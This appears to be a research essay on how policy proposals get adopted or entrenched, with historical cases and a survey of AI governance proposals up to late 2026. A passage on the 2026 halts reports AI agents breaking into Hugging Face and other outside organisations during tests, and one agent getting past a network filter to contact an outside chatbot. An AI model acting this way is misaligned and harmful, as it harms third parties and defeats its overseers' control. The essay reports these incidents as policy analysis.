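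Wiretaps for terrorism crimes and searches with delayed notice are the best examples of refused powers that returned. Congress had already accepted weaker versions of the other three in 1998, in an annual intelligence bill that few people noticed. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) covers the later expansion of the roving wiretap and business records powers.

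The Justice Department presented the age of these ideas as a virtue. Its *Highlights of the USA PATRIOT Act* calls the changes modest and incremental. *The USA PATRIOT Act*, a department booklet, points out that investigators could already get wiretaps for mail fraud and passport fraud, but not for some of the crimes that terrorists commit. It also quotes Biden's October 2001 speech, "What's good for the mob should be good for terrorists." The department had an obvious interest in making the law sound ordinary, but its argument helps explain why these powers were easier to pass than new ones would have been. Prosecutors had used versions of them for years, so they were clearly feasible.

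The number of rival proposals explains less. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a different bill, with more safeguards. IEEE Spectrum's *Bush and Congress Converge on Antiterrorism Legislation* describes how the House leadership replaced it at the last minute with a near-copy of the Senate's bill. The House passed the replacement by 337 to 79. In the Senate, Russ Feingold had proposed requiring agents using a roving wiretap to check that their target was actually using the phone. His proposal failed, and he was the only senator to vote against the bill. Members of Congress therefore had written alternatives, but the leaders who controlled the timetable preferred the administration's version.

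Some other ideas from the 1990s were also available in 2001 but were not adopted. In 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government held a spare set of keys. It failed after companies and privacy groups objected. Two days after the September 11 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law to guarantee the government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within about five weeks. By then many businesses relied on strong encryption, and foreign software would have been beyond the law's reach. The proposal was ready when the crisis came, but it still looked unworkable.

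The opportunity didn't last long. In 2003 someone leaked a Justice Department draft proposing further powers, which critics named Patriot Act II. That July, the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience* reported that a congressional inquiry into the intelligence agencies' failures before the attacks had made some members of Congress reluctant to give those agencies much more power.

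The attacks also led to the adoption of delayed-notice searches, a proposal that had little to do with terrorism. Supporters had wanted the searches for drug cases and, like Kingdon's public transport campaigners, attached their existing proposal to a new problem. Investigators used the searches mostly for drug cases. In the year to September 2010, about three-quarters of roughly 4,000 requests concerned drugs, and fewer than 1% concerned terrorism.

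Congress limited some of the risk of acting in haste by setting sixteen sections to expire on 31 December 2005, so their supporters would have to win another vote to keep them. These included the sections on terrorism wiretaps and roving wiretaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*. The Department of Justice argued for keeping all sixteen, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen permanent. It kept renewing the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, until they lapsed in March 2020. The section on delayed-notice searches never had an expiry date.

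### Guaranteed income from 1964 to Nixon

In March 1964 more than thirty writers, scientists and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The group had ties to a research centre run by Robert Hutchins, who had led the committee behind the Chicago world constitution. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", meaning computers combined with automatic machines. The signatories predicted that these machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Wages would then no longer be a reliable way to distribute those goods, so the signatories wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

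This was an advance governance proposal, because the automated economy it was meant for hadn't arrived. It didn't arrive in the next few years either. Unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later in 1964, but the idea didn't originate with the memorandum, since President Kennedy had suggested a similar body the year before. The commission included business leaders, trade unionists and the economist Robert Solow. In its report of February 1966, it rejected the idea that automation was about to abolish work, and blamed most unemployment on weak demand. It still recommended a minimum income for families, along with public jobs for people who couldn't find other work. The memorandum's signatories had proposed a similar policy, although their forecast was nearly the opposite.

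Economists had been working on the same idea for different reasons. Friedman proposed a negative income tax in 1962. People below a certain income would receive money from the tax system instead of paying into it, and would lose only part of the payment as they earned more. He wanted it to replace most existing welfare programmes. From 1965, officials running Johnson's anti-poverty programme developed their own versions. In 1968 John Kenneth Galbraith, Paul Samuelson, James Tobin and two other economists wrote a public letter calling for an income guarantee at the official poverty line. About 1,200 economists signed it, as Jacobin's *Nixon’s Basic Income Plan* (2016) describes.

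When Nixon took office in January 1969, some of these officials were still in their jobs. Welfare rolls were rising even though work was plentiful, and the new administration wanted reform. The officials offered a version of the negative income tax, and Nixon's adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan championed it. Nixon announced it as the Family Assistance Plan on 8 August 1969.

The plan would have given $500 a year for each adult and $300 for each child, according to Zelleke in *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan*. A couple with two children and no other income would have received $1,600, less than half the poverty line. They could have earned $720 without losing any of it. Each dollar after that would have reduced the payment by 50 cents, so the payment would have ended when their earnings reached $3,920. Only families with children would have qualified,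 and parents who could work would have had to register for jobs or training. According to Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*, Nixon refused to call this a guaranteed income because he thought the phrase implied a right without responsibilities.

The House passed the plan in April 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it that November. Conservatives thought it would discourage work. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people on welfare, wanted $5,500 for a family of four and campaigned against the bill. The House passed a revised version in 1971, and Congress dropped it in 1972. In Herweg's terms, the plan got through the agenda window but failed in the decision window.

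Two smaller programmes followed. The 1972 law that left out the family plan created a guaranteed minimum income for elderly, blind and disabled people, which still exists. In 1975 Congress created the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages. Russell Long, the senator who did most to stop the plan, had promoted the credit as an alternative that would pay nothing to people without work. *Nixon's Family Assistance Plan*, a student research poster by Doff, is therefore only half right to present the credit as a return of the plan's ideas. The 1972 programme is a better case of partial survival.

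The *Triple Revolution* memorandum probably had little effect on any of this. Nixon argued for the plan in terms of welfare and work incentives, and he did not predict that machines would replace workers. The officials who designed it drew on the economists' proposals, which were older and more detailed. The memorandum may have made guaranteed income better known, but it also tied the idea to a forecast that soon looked wrong. The commission's report probably helped a little more, since respectable people from business and labour endorsed the idea in it, but officials were already working on negative income taxes when it appeared.

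So guaranteed income is a good example of an idea that returned, and a poor example of an early document that did.

### What a shortage of rivals can mean

Neither case shows a plan winning because it had no rivals. Nixon's officials could choose among several income plans, and Congress had more than one antiterrorism bill. Plans without rivals may still do well elsewhere, but a shortage of rivals can mean two different things.

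A proposal may have few rivals because few people have had time to think about the subject. If a crisis then forces governments to act, a weak plan may get through because nobody has anything to compare it with. There may also be few rivals because people with power don't care about the subject. Experts and interest groups write plans when they think somebody might adopt them, so a lack of plans may be a sign that no opportunity to get one adopted is coming.

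The second effect can easily outweigh the first. Suppose a neglected subject has only one plan, and the government has a 2% chance of acting on the subject within twenty years. Even if the government is certain to choose that plan when it acts, the plan has only a 2% chance of adoption. Now suppose a subject that many powerful people care about has five equally attractive plans and a 40% chance of government action in the same period. Each plan then has an 8% chance of adoption, four times as high.

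A lone plan may also lose its advantage as soon as people start taking the subject seriously. The Soviet Union proposed a rival to the Baruch Plan five days after Baruch presented it. Even without a rival plan, governments can always do nothing or give more money to an existing agency.

Having many rivals is just as hard to interpret. Competition can improve a proposal, because each side has a reason to look for faults in the others' plans. British objections to White's design, for example, won IMF members more freedom over their exchange rates.

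Rival proposals can also divide people who all want change. Suppose nine legislators dislike the present law but split evenly among three replacements, and each would rather keep the present law than accept either of the other two. The present law survives. Something close to this happened in Britain on 27 March 2019, when MPs voted on eight ways of handling Brexit and rejected them all. The next week they voted on four options and rejected those too, one by only three votes. Members could vote for as many options as they wanted, but some opposed an acceptable compromise because they hoped to get something better. The many peace plans of the 1940s seem to have had a similar effect on the US senators who heard about them. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which summarizes Kingdon's work, lists several reasons a window closes, and one is that no single alternative emerges.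 An early coalition can sometimes avoid this by starting without the others.

To separate these readings, a researcher would need to record the number of rivals before each window opened, then measure how often a subject gets a window at all and how often a given plan wins once it has one. If plans are scarce mainly because people are indifferent to the subject, subjects with a single plan should seldom get a window. If having few rivals lets weak plans through, single plans should win unusually often when a window opens, and governments should have to correct them more often afterwards.

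Records of how officials made the choice would help too. A memo comparing four options and rejecting three is evidence of a real choice, even if the public had heard of only one. If officials copied a draft's wording, including its mistakes, and never asked for alternatives, they probably adopted it because it was the one available. Such records could also show whether officials adopted compute thresholds for AI after comparing them with other rules or for lack of alternatives.

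### Ignored proposals may be dormant

An early count of failed proposals will understate how many governments eventually adopt. In August 2001, a count of failed surveillance proposals would have included terrorism wiretaps and delayed-notice searches, but both became law two months later. In 1965, floating exchange rates would have looked like an idea that interested only economists, but governments later adopted them.

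The size of the error depends on how long proposals stay available. If a proposal has a 2% chance of adoption each year, about 10% of such proposals will be in force after five years and about 45% after thirty. A researcher can treat proposals not yet adopted as unfinished cases, much as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treated international organisations that were still running. The researcher should also record whether a window has opened for each proposal. Even a plan that officials turned down in a crisis may return, however, as the wiretap powers did.

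If "dormant" covers anything that might be adopted one day, no proposal ever counts as ignored, and every failure can be explained away. Many proposals become obsolete or unworkable as conditions change. The original American offer to Stalin depended on the United States being the only country with the bomb, so it lost most of its point when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The Clipper chip became unworkable once strong encryption was widespread. A constant 2% a year is therefore probably too high for old plans, and a count should stop treating a proposal as dormant once the conditions it was written for have gone.

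Dormant proposals may also get worse with age. Officials who find an old draft during a crisis may not have time to ask whether its writer still believes it. They could then hastily adopt a plan that has gone unread for twenty years, along with its outdated assumptions.

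## What has happened to early proposals for governing advanced AI?

Some early proposals for governing AI became law within a few years, so it is possible to follow proposals from the start instead of working back from the ones that succeeded. The table shows where six well-known proposals stood at the end of 2026. The organisations in it include METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

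| Proposal | First stated | Proposed by | Adopted by | Main rivals | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | 2023 | Policy researchers, some of them at AI companies | US president (2023), EU (2024), California and New York (2025) | Tests of ability, training cost, size of developer | US order revoked, EU and California rules in force, New York's from January 2027 |
| Frontier safety frameworks | September 2023 | METR and Anthropic | AI companies, EU, California, New York | Government licences, safety limits fixed in law | Adopted, with contents that companies keep revising |
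| International agency modelled on the IAEA | By 2019 | Academics, later OpenAI's leaders | Nobody | Scientific panel, several overlapping bodies | Debated, not adopted |
| Six-month pause | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody | Safety frameworks, summits | Debated and dropped |
| International scientific panel | 2018 | French and Canadian governments | UN General Assembly (2025) | Expert reports commissioned by governments | Adopted |
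| Windfall clause on AI profits | 2020 | O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford | Nobody | Taxes, caps on investors' returns | Not adopted, and no company has earned enough to trigger it |

Three of the six proposals are in force somewhere, but the six are among the best known of a great many, so this share isn't a base rate for early proposals.

Three years is long enough to see whether anyone adopts a proposal, but hardly long enough to see entrenchment, which becomes visible only once a rule no longer serves its purpose. British scientists worked under the 14-day limit on embryo research for 26 years before it hindered them. Most of the AI rules in the table have applied for less than two years, and the EU's compute threshold is the only one that many people already call outdated.

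### What a compute threshold counts

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on its training data. This mostly takes additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations. For the standard kind of language model, a common approximation is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

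Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws.

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody could reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities. Developers could, however, estimate a model's compute before training began, and more compute had generally produced more capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators want to catch and what they can measure. A compute threshold also spares most of the industry because, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

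The idea of regulating the most capable AI models moved quickly from research into policy. Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, including staff at OpenAI and Microsoft, published an influential case for it in July 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they were protecting it and how it had performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

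Biden's officials intended these numbers as a stopgap. The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied them only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the secretary would then update regularly. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

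The temporary computing threshold in Biden's executive order has outlasted the order. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", the same wording as in Biden's order. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same figure. GATT's provisional protocol lasted in a similar way.

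The copied wording suggests that California's drafters used an existing text, but they had alternatives. The vetoed SB 1047 had relied on the cost of training, and the California report discussed several other kinds of threshold. SB 53 itself combines two kinds, with its heaviest duties applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### How newer methods weakened the measure

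The count of training computing leaves out inference, the computing a finished model does when people use it. Since late 2024, developers have made models much better at hard problems by having them reason at length before answering. If a model writes a hundred times as much reasoning, it needs roughly a hundred times as much computing to answer, but its training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

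Training has also become more efficient. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If so, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later (10²⁶ ÷ 3³). A model with that ability would then fall below even the EU's threshold.

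A developer can also build on someone else's training. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and gains much of the larger model's ability. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little more, usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Thresholds are also hard to enforce. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't always disclose or even track the exact compute they use. They can also spread training across many sites.

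Compute thresholds can miss models as prominent as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU's threshold.

The EU threshold may also soon cover more models than its drafters intended. Companies keep buying more computing power, so ordinary models eventually pass a threshold that only one or two had reached in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass it within months.

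Raising the threshold would spare ordinary models but miss even more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. *Beyond Training* still considers thresholds a useful first screen for finding models that need a closer look, which is a more modest use than deciding which models are dangerous. The leading developers almost certainly still use far more than 10²⁵ operations for their best models, so the laws reach the companies that most worried legislators.

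### Who can change the numbers

Formally, the EU's threshold is easy to change. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend it by delegated act to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact warrant it.

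So far the Commission has not changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, and it made no change by the end of the year.

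The AI Act can be amended. In July 2026 the EU gave companies more time to meet its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from this wider reform, and companies value stable rules while they prepare to comply.

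The director of the US National Institutes of Health had a similar power over the recombinant DNA guidelines and relaxed them after two and a half years. The EU's compute threshold has gone longer without a revision, since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. A simple revision procedure evidently isn't enough if the officials in charge have little reason to use it. The threshold isn't yet entrenched, because the Commission hasn't tried and failed to change it, and the Commission's power to designate individual models limits the harm that an outdated threshold can do.

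In California, the legislature would have to vote to change the definitions in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to them every year from 2027, so legislators should at least be presented with the question regularly.

The federal government has meanwhile adopted an alternative to measuring compute. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains no compute figure. It calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

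Testing a model's abilities avoids most of the problems with counting operations, and officials can revise a test without a vote. But a company can decline to take part, and outsiders can't check whether a classified threshold makes sense. The order also covers only cyber abilities, whereas Biden's reporting rule applied to any sufficiently large model.

### How safety frameworks entered law

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might test whether a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and set out in advance what security and safeguards it would need before training or releasing a model that can.

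METR and Anthropic published the first versions of responsible scaling policies in September 2023. At that time, the idea depended heavily on a company's promise to pause if a model was about to become dangerous before the safeguards were ready, and to resume only once they were. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies by 2025.

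Legislators then made the documents compulsory. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's law will do the same. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which calls for a "Safety and Security Framework". Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order companies to withdraw models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

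The European version sets out in some detail how companies should organise themselves. One commitment in the code requires them to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the code, mainly explains this one measure.

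### How their content changed

Companies were weakening their promises to pause development while legislators were making safety frameworks compulsory. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

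SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks by then. It requires a company to keep to the published version of its framework and to explain any important change within 30 days, but it does not specify what the framework must promise. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weaker promise and keeping it.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. The people who wrote the 2023 policies also knew little about how to measure dangerous abilities, so a law that froze the policies' wording would have been premature. But the pledge to pause was the part that would have set Anthropic back the most, and Anthropic removed it as competition was making it harder to keep. Scientists who controlled their own rules on recombinant DNA at least had evidence that the danger was lower than they had feared, whereas the most capable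 AI models were becoming more dangerous.

The EU code still includes a conditional stop, under which a company should continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", although the Commission can now challenge them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. How the Commission responds to their answers will be an early sign of whether the code can hold companies to limits they would rather relax.

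Developers have adopted safety frameworks and have already revised them. Laws in several places now assume that each large developer has a framework. This will make the frameworks hard to get rid of, though the promises in them remain easy to change.

### The call for a pause and the halts of 2026

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped training and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

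In 2026 some AI companies halted some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause most other work with its most capable models. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

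The incidents seem to have driven these halts. Each halt came within weeks of a company discovering what its own models had done, and applied to the kinds of work that seemed most likely to cause a repeat. The 2023 letter had instead called for every laboratory to halt at once, based on how powerful a model was and whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Safety frameworks probably had more influence than the letter. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. The framework had included that level since its first version in December 2023. The break-in had already alarmed the company, and the existing category gave it a way to decide which work to stop.

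Anthropic halted some work six months after giving up its general promise to pause, so it evidently did not need a written pledge to stop briefly after an embarrassing failure. A pledge might have mattered more for a long and costly halt, but nobody has tested that.

The closest parallel to the 2023 letter is a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He argued that the industry should slow down, that outside evaluators should work inside the companies, and that the companies should get an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety. The letter had also asked for shared safety rules and independent audits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had already put much of this into law in August 2025, which Amodei doesn't mention. That is fair about outside checks, but the AI Act does not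 set a pace for the industry.

Amodei could have reached similar conclusions without the letter, since people worried about a race between companies tend to suggest audits and coordination. The letter may have made the idea of slowing down more familiar. But no company or government has adopted a recognisable part of its main request, so the proposal counts as debated and dropped.

### Agencies and treaties on the nuclear model

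Academics were discussing the IAEA as a model for AI by 2019. The idea became much better known in May 2023, when Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need a similar agency. It would inspect AI developers or their computing equipment to check that they were keeping to agreed limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds national compute thresholds to the plan and proposes access to the newest chips as a reward for states that take part.

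No government has set up an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of those discussing an IAEA for AI stressed its limits. Software is much harder to monitor than uranium, private companies develop most AI, and AI may change faster than an international agency can respond. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

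Some researchers think monitoring is manageable. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz discusses, compared AI with nuclear arms control and argued that inspectors could concentrate on chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Others point out that chips are easier to hide than bomb material because they aren't radioactive. They add that anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can copy them.

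Hatz defends the comparison, arguing that nuclear history supplies useful concepts, shows what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious plans respectable enough to discuss. But her review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. People who think the comparison is useless are less likely to write such works, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of how far to trust it.

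The Baruch Plan has also gained new supporters. Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024 to promote a treaty led by the United States and China. According to Guerreschi, it has ten member organisations, more than forty advisers and a budget of $7,500 a month. One member is a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which traces its origins to 1947. The coalition focuses on about a dozen people who might influence President Trump, including Vice President JD Vance and Altman.

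Guerreschi also lists well-known people who he says have called for or endorsed the Baruch Plan as a model, including Bengio and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. He makes clear that they are not members. Some seem only to have mentioned the plan or called it worth exploring, which is much weaker than backing a particular treaty.

Guerreschi's case to Trump repeats a weakness of the 1946 plan. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected that plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Guerreschi tells American readers that his treaty would secure US economic leadership and prevent Chinese dominance. That argument may appeal to the White House, but China would also have to sign the treaty.

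The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a treaty of sixteen articles and an inspection body named to echo the IAEA. He and his colleagues published a full version that November.

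Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would have made training DeepSeek-R1 illegal. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden new ones.

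A limit on compute alone would not work for long. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, inspectors will have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make general AI more capable. They admit such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea, and Scher described checking compliance as one of the plan's weak points.

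The drafters considered the risk that the treaty would be too rigid. Governments could alter its thresholds after it took effect, and changing the agreement would require only a small number of parties. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. This arrangement should make it easier to amend than the UN Charter, but it might also let two powers keep restrictions that suited them after everyone else wanted those restrictions lifted. The halt could last for decades and would end only when conditions such as a long record of success in AI safety research had been met.

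Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose to begin with easier steps, such as measures to build confidence between governments, and hope to have a text ready when leaders want one. But they warn that advances in AI could make the draft less effective in the meantime. Scher also assumed that nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. Once someone has, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspection. OpenAI classified Astra as "critical" for cyber ability in September 2026, barely a year after Scher's talk.

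Scher also mentioned an economic difference that may matter more than any technical one. The treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals affected a market of about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion. Comparing annual sales with the value of a company's shares exaggerates the gap, but governments would clearly be giving up much more than they did under the ozone treaty.

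Governments have begun with smaller steps, none of which involves inspection or a limit on training. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and regular talks on superintelligence. Uuk reported in November that Brussels was hoping for a global AI deal after the US midterm elections.

### Rules for current models and plans for AGI

The proposal for a scientific panel did much better than the one for an agency. In 2018, France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI modeled on the UN's climate panel, but it turned into a looser partnership of governments. The idea returned in 2023, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member panel to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The panel can't inspect anyone or tell governments what to do, so they can ignore findings they dislike.

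Governments have mostly adopted proposals for companies to measure, test and publish, or for scientists to write reports. They passed over proposals that would have required a company to stop, a state to accept inspectors or a rich firm to share its profits. The record on near-term rules is therefore weak evidence about whether governments would adopt plans for a world with AGI, which usually require much larger concessions, often from rival states. No country has yet had to decide whether to make those concessions. For example, a state legislature's approval of a 10²⁶ compute threshold is little evidence of whether the United States and China would share control of a superintelligence.

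The rejected plans are hard to interpret too, because some were written for conditions that haven't arrived. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the windfall clause in January 2020. Under the clause, a company would promise to give away part of any profits beyond an extraordinary level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. They reasoned that this would be easier to promise while such profits still seemed remote.

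No major developer has signed a windfall clause, which would take effect only if a company earned more than about $1 trillion in a year. No company has come close to that. OpenAI adopted a related idea in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in 2025, when it was raising very large sums and the limit had begun to matter to investors. The nonprofit received shares in the company instead.

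## If most proposals are ignored, does entrenchment still matter?

People who write plans for advanced AI still have reason to worry about entrenchment, even though governments and companies will probably ignore most of those plans. Each plan may have only a small chance of becoming entrenched, but the chances add up over many plans, just as there are car crashes every day even though nearly every journey ends safely.

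Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal has a 2% chance of adoption and that an adopted proposal has a 60% chance of becoming entrenched. Each proposal then has a 1.2% chance of becoming entrenched (0.02 × 0.6). Among 50 independent proposals, the chance that at least one becomes entrenched is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. Among 200, it is about 91%. So even though each writer can be almost certain that their own plan will never become entrenched, at least one of the 200 probably will.

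The 60% is probably too high because it is roughly the share of international organisations that have survived for any reason, including being useful. If only 10% of adopted proposals became entrenched, the chance of at least one would be about 10% among 50 proposals and 33% among 200. The adoption rate is also uncertain, with measured rates ranging from 0.2% to 64% depending on the kind of proposal.

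The calculation also counts every entrenched rule equally, so a pointless reporting form weighs as much as the Security Council veto.

### When proposals compete for the same place

The figures of 45% and 91% assume that the fate of one proposal does not affect the others, which is unrealistic when several are for the same institution. Suppose all 200 proposals are designs for an international AI agency, and there is a 40% chance that governments create one agency and no chance that they create more. The chance of an entrenched agency is then 24% (0.4 × 0.6), and it would be the same with 50 designs. Going from 50 designs to 200 changes which one governments pick, and perhaps how good it is, and lowers each design's chance of adoption from 0.8% to 0.2%.

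Suppose instead that the 200 proposals cover ten subjects, with twenty proposals for each, and governments have a 40% chance of acting on each subject. Each proposal again has a 2% chance of adoption, but the chance of at least one entrenched rule is about 94%. That chance therefore depends much more on how many subjects governments might act on than on how many people write about them.

Proposals can also succeed together. A sense of crisis can make otherwise unrealistic proposals more acceptable, according to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Suppose there are 200 proposals on separate subjects and a 10% chance of a crisis. Each proposal has a 20% chance of being adopted if the crisis happens, and no chance otherwise. The average chance of adoption is still 2%, but the chance that at least one proposal becomes entrenched is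 now only about 10%. If the crisis does happen, about 24 proposals will become entrenched. People would be reassured by decades of ignored proposals, and then governments would adopt dozens of them when officials had the least time to read them.

### What one more proposal risks, and what it might gain

Someone deciding whether to publish a plan needs to know what that one plan adds. The expected harm is:

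A × E × D × L

A is the chance that a plan is adopted, and E is the chance that it becomes entrenched once adopted. D is the chance that it then displaces something better, and L is the loss if it does.

The expected benefit of having a usable plan ready is:

A × B × G

B is the chance that an adopted plan is better than what officials would otherwise have done, and G is the gain if it is. E doesn't appear in the benefit because a good plan can help even if governments replace it later.

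Both expressions contain A, so it cancels out of the comparison. Publishing does more good than harm if B × G is larger than E × D × L. A low adoption rate reduces the expected harm and the expected benefit in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

The table shows this with invented values. It starts with a 2% chance of adoption and a 60% chance of entrenchment. The proposal has a 25% chance of displacing something better, for a loss of 100 units, and a 40% chance of improving matters, for a gain of 50 units.

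| Change to the starting values | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Adoption 20% | 3.00 | 4.00 | +1.00 |
| Entrenchment 10% | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 |
| Displacing something better 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Loss of 1,000 units | 3.00 | 0.40 | −2.60 |

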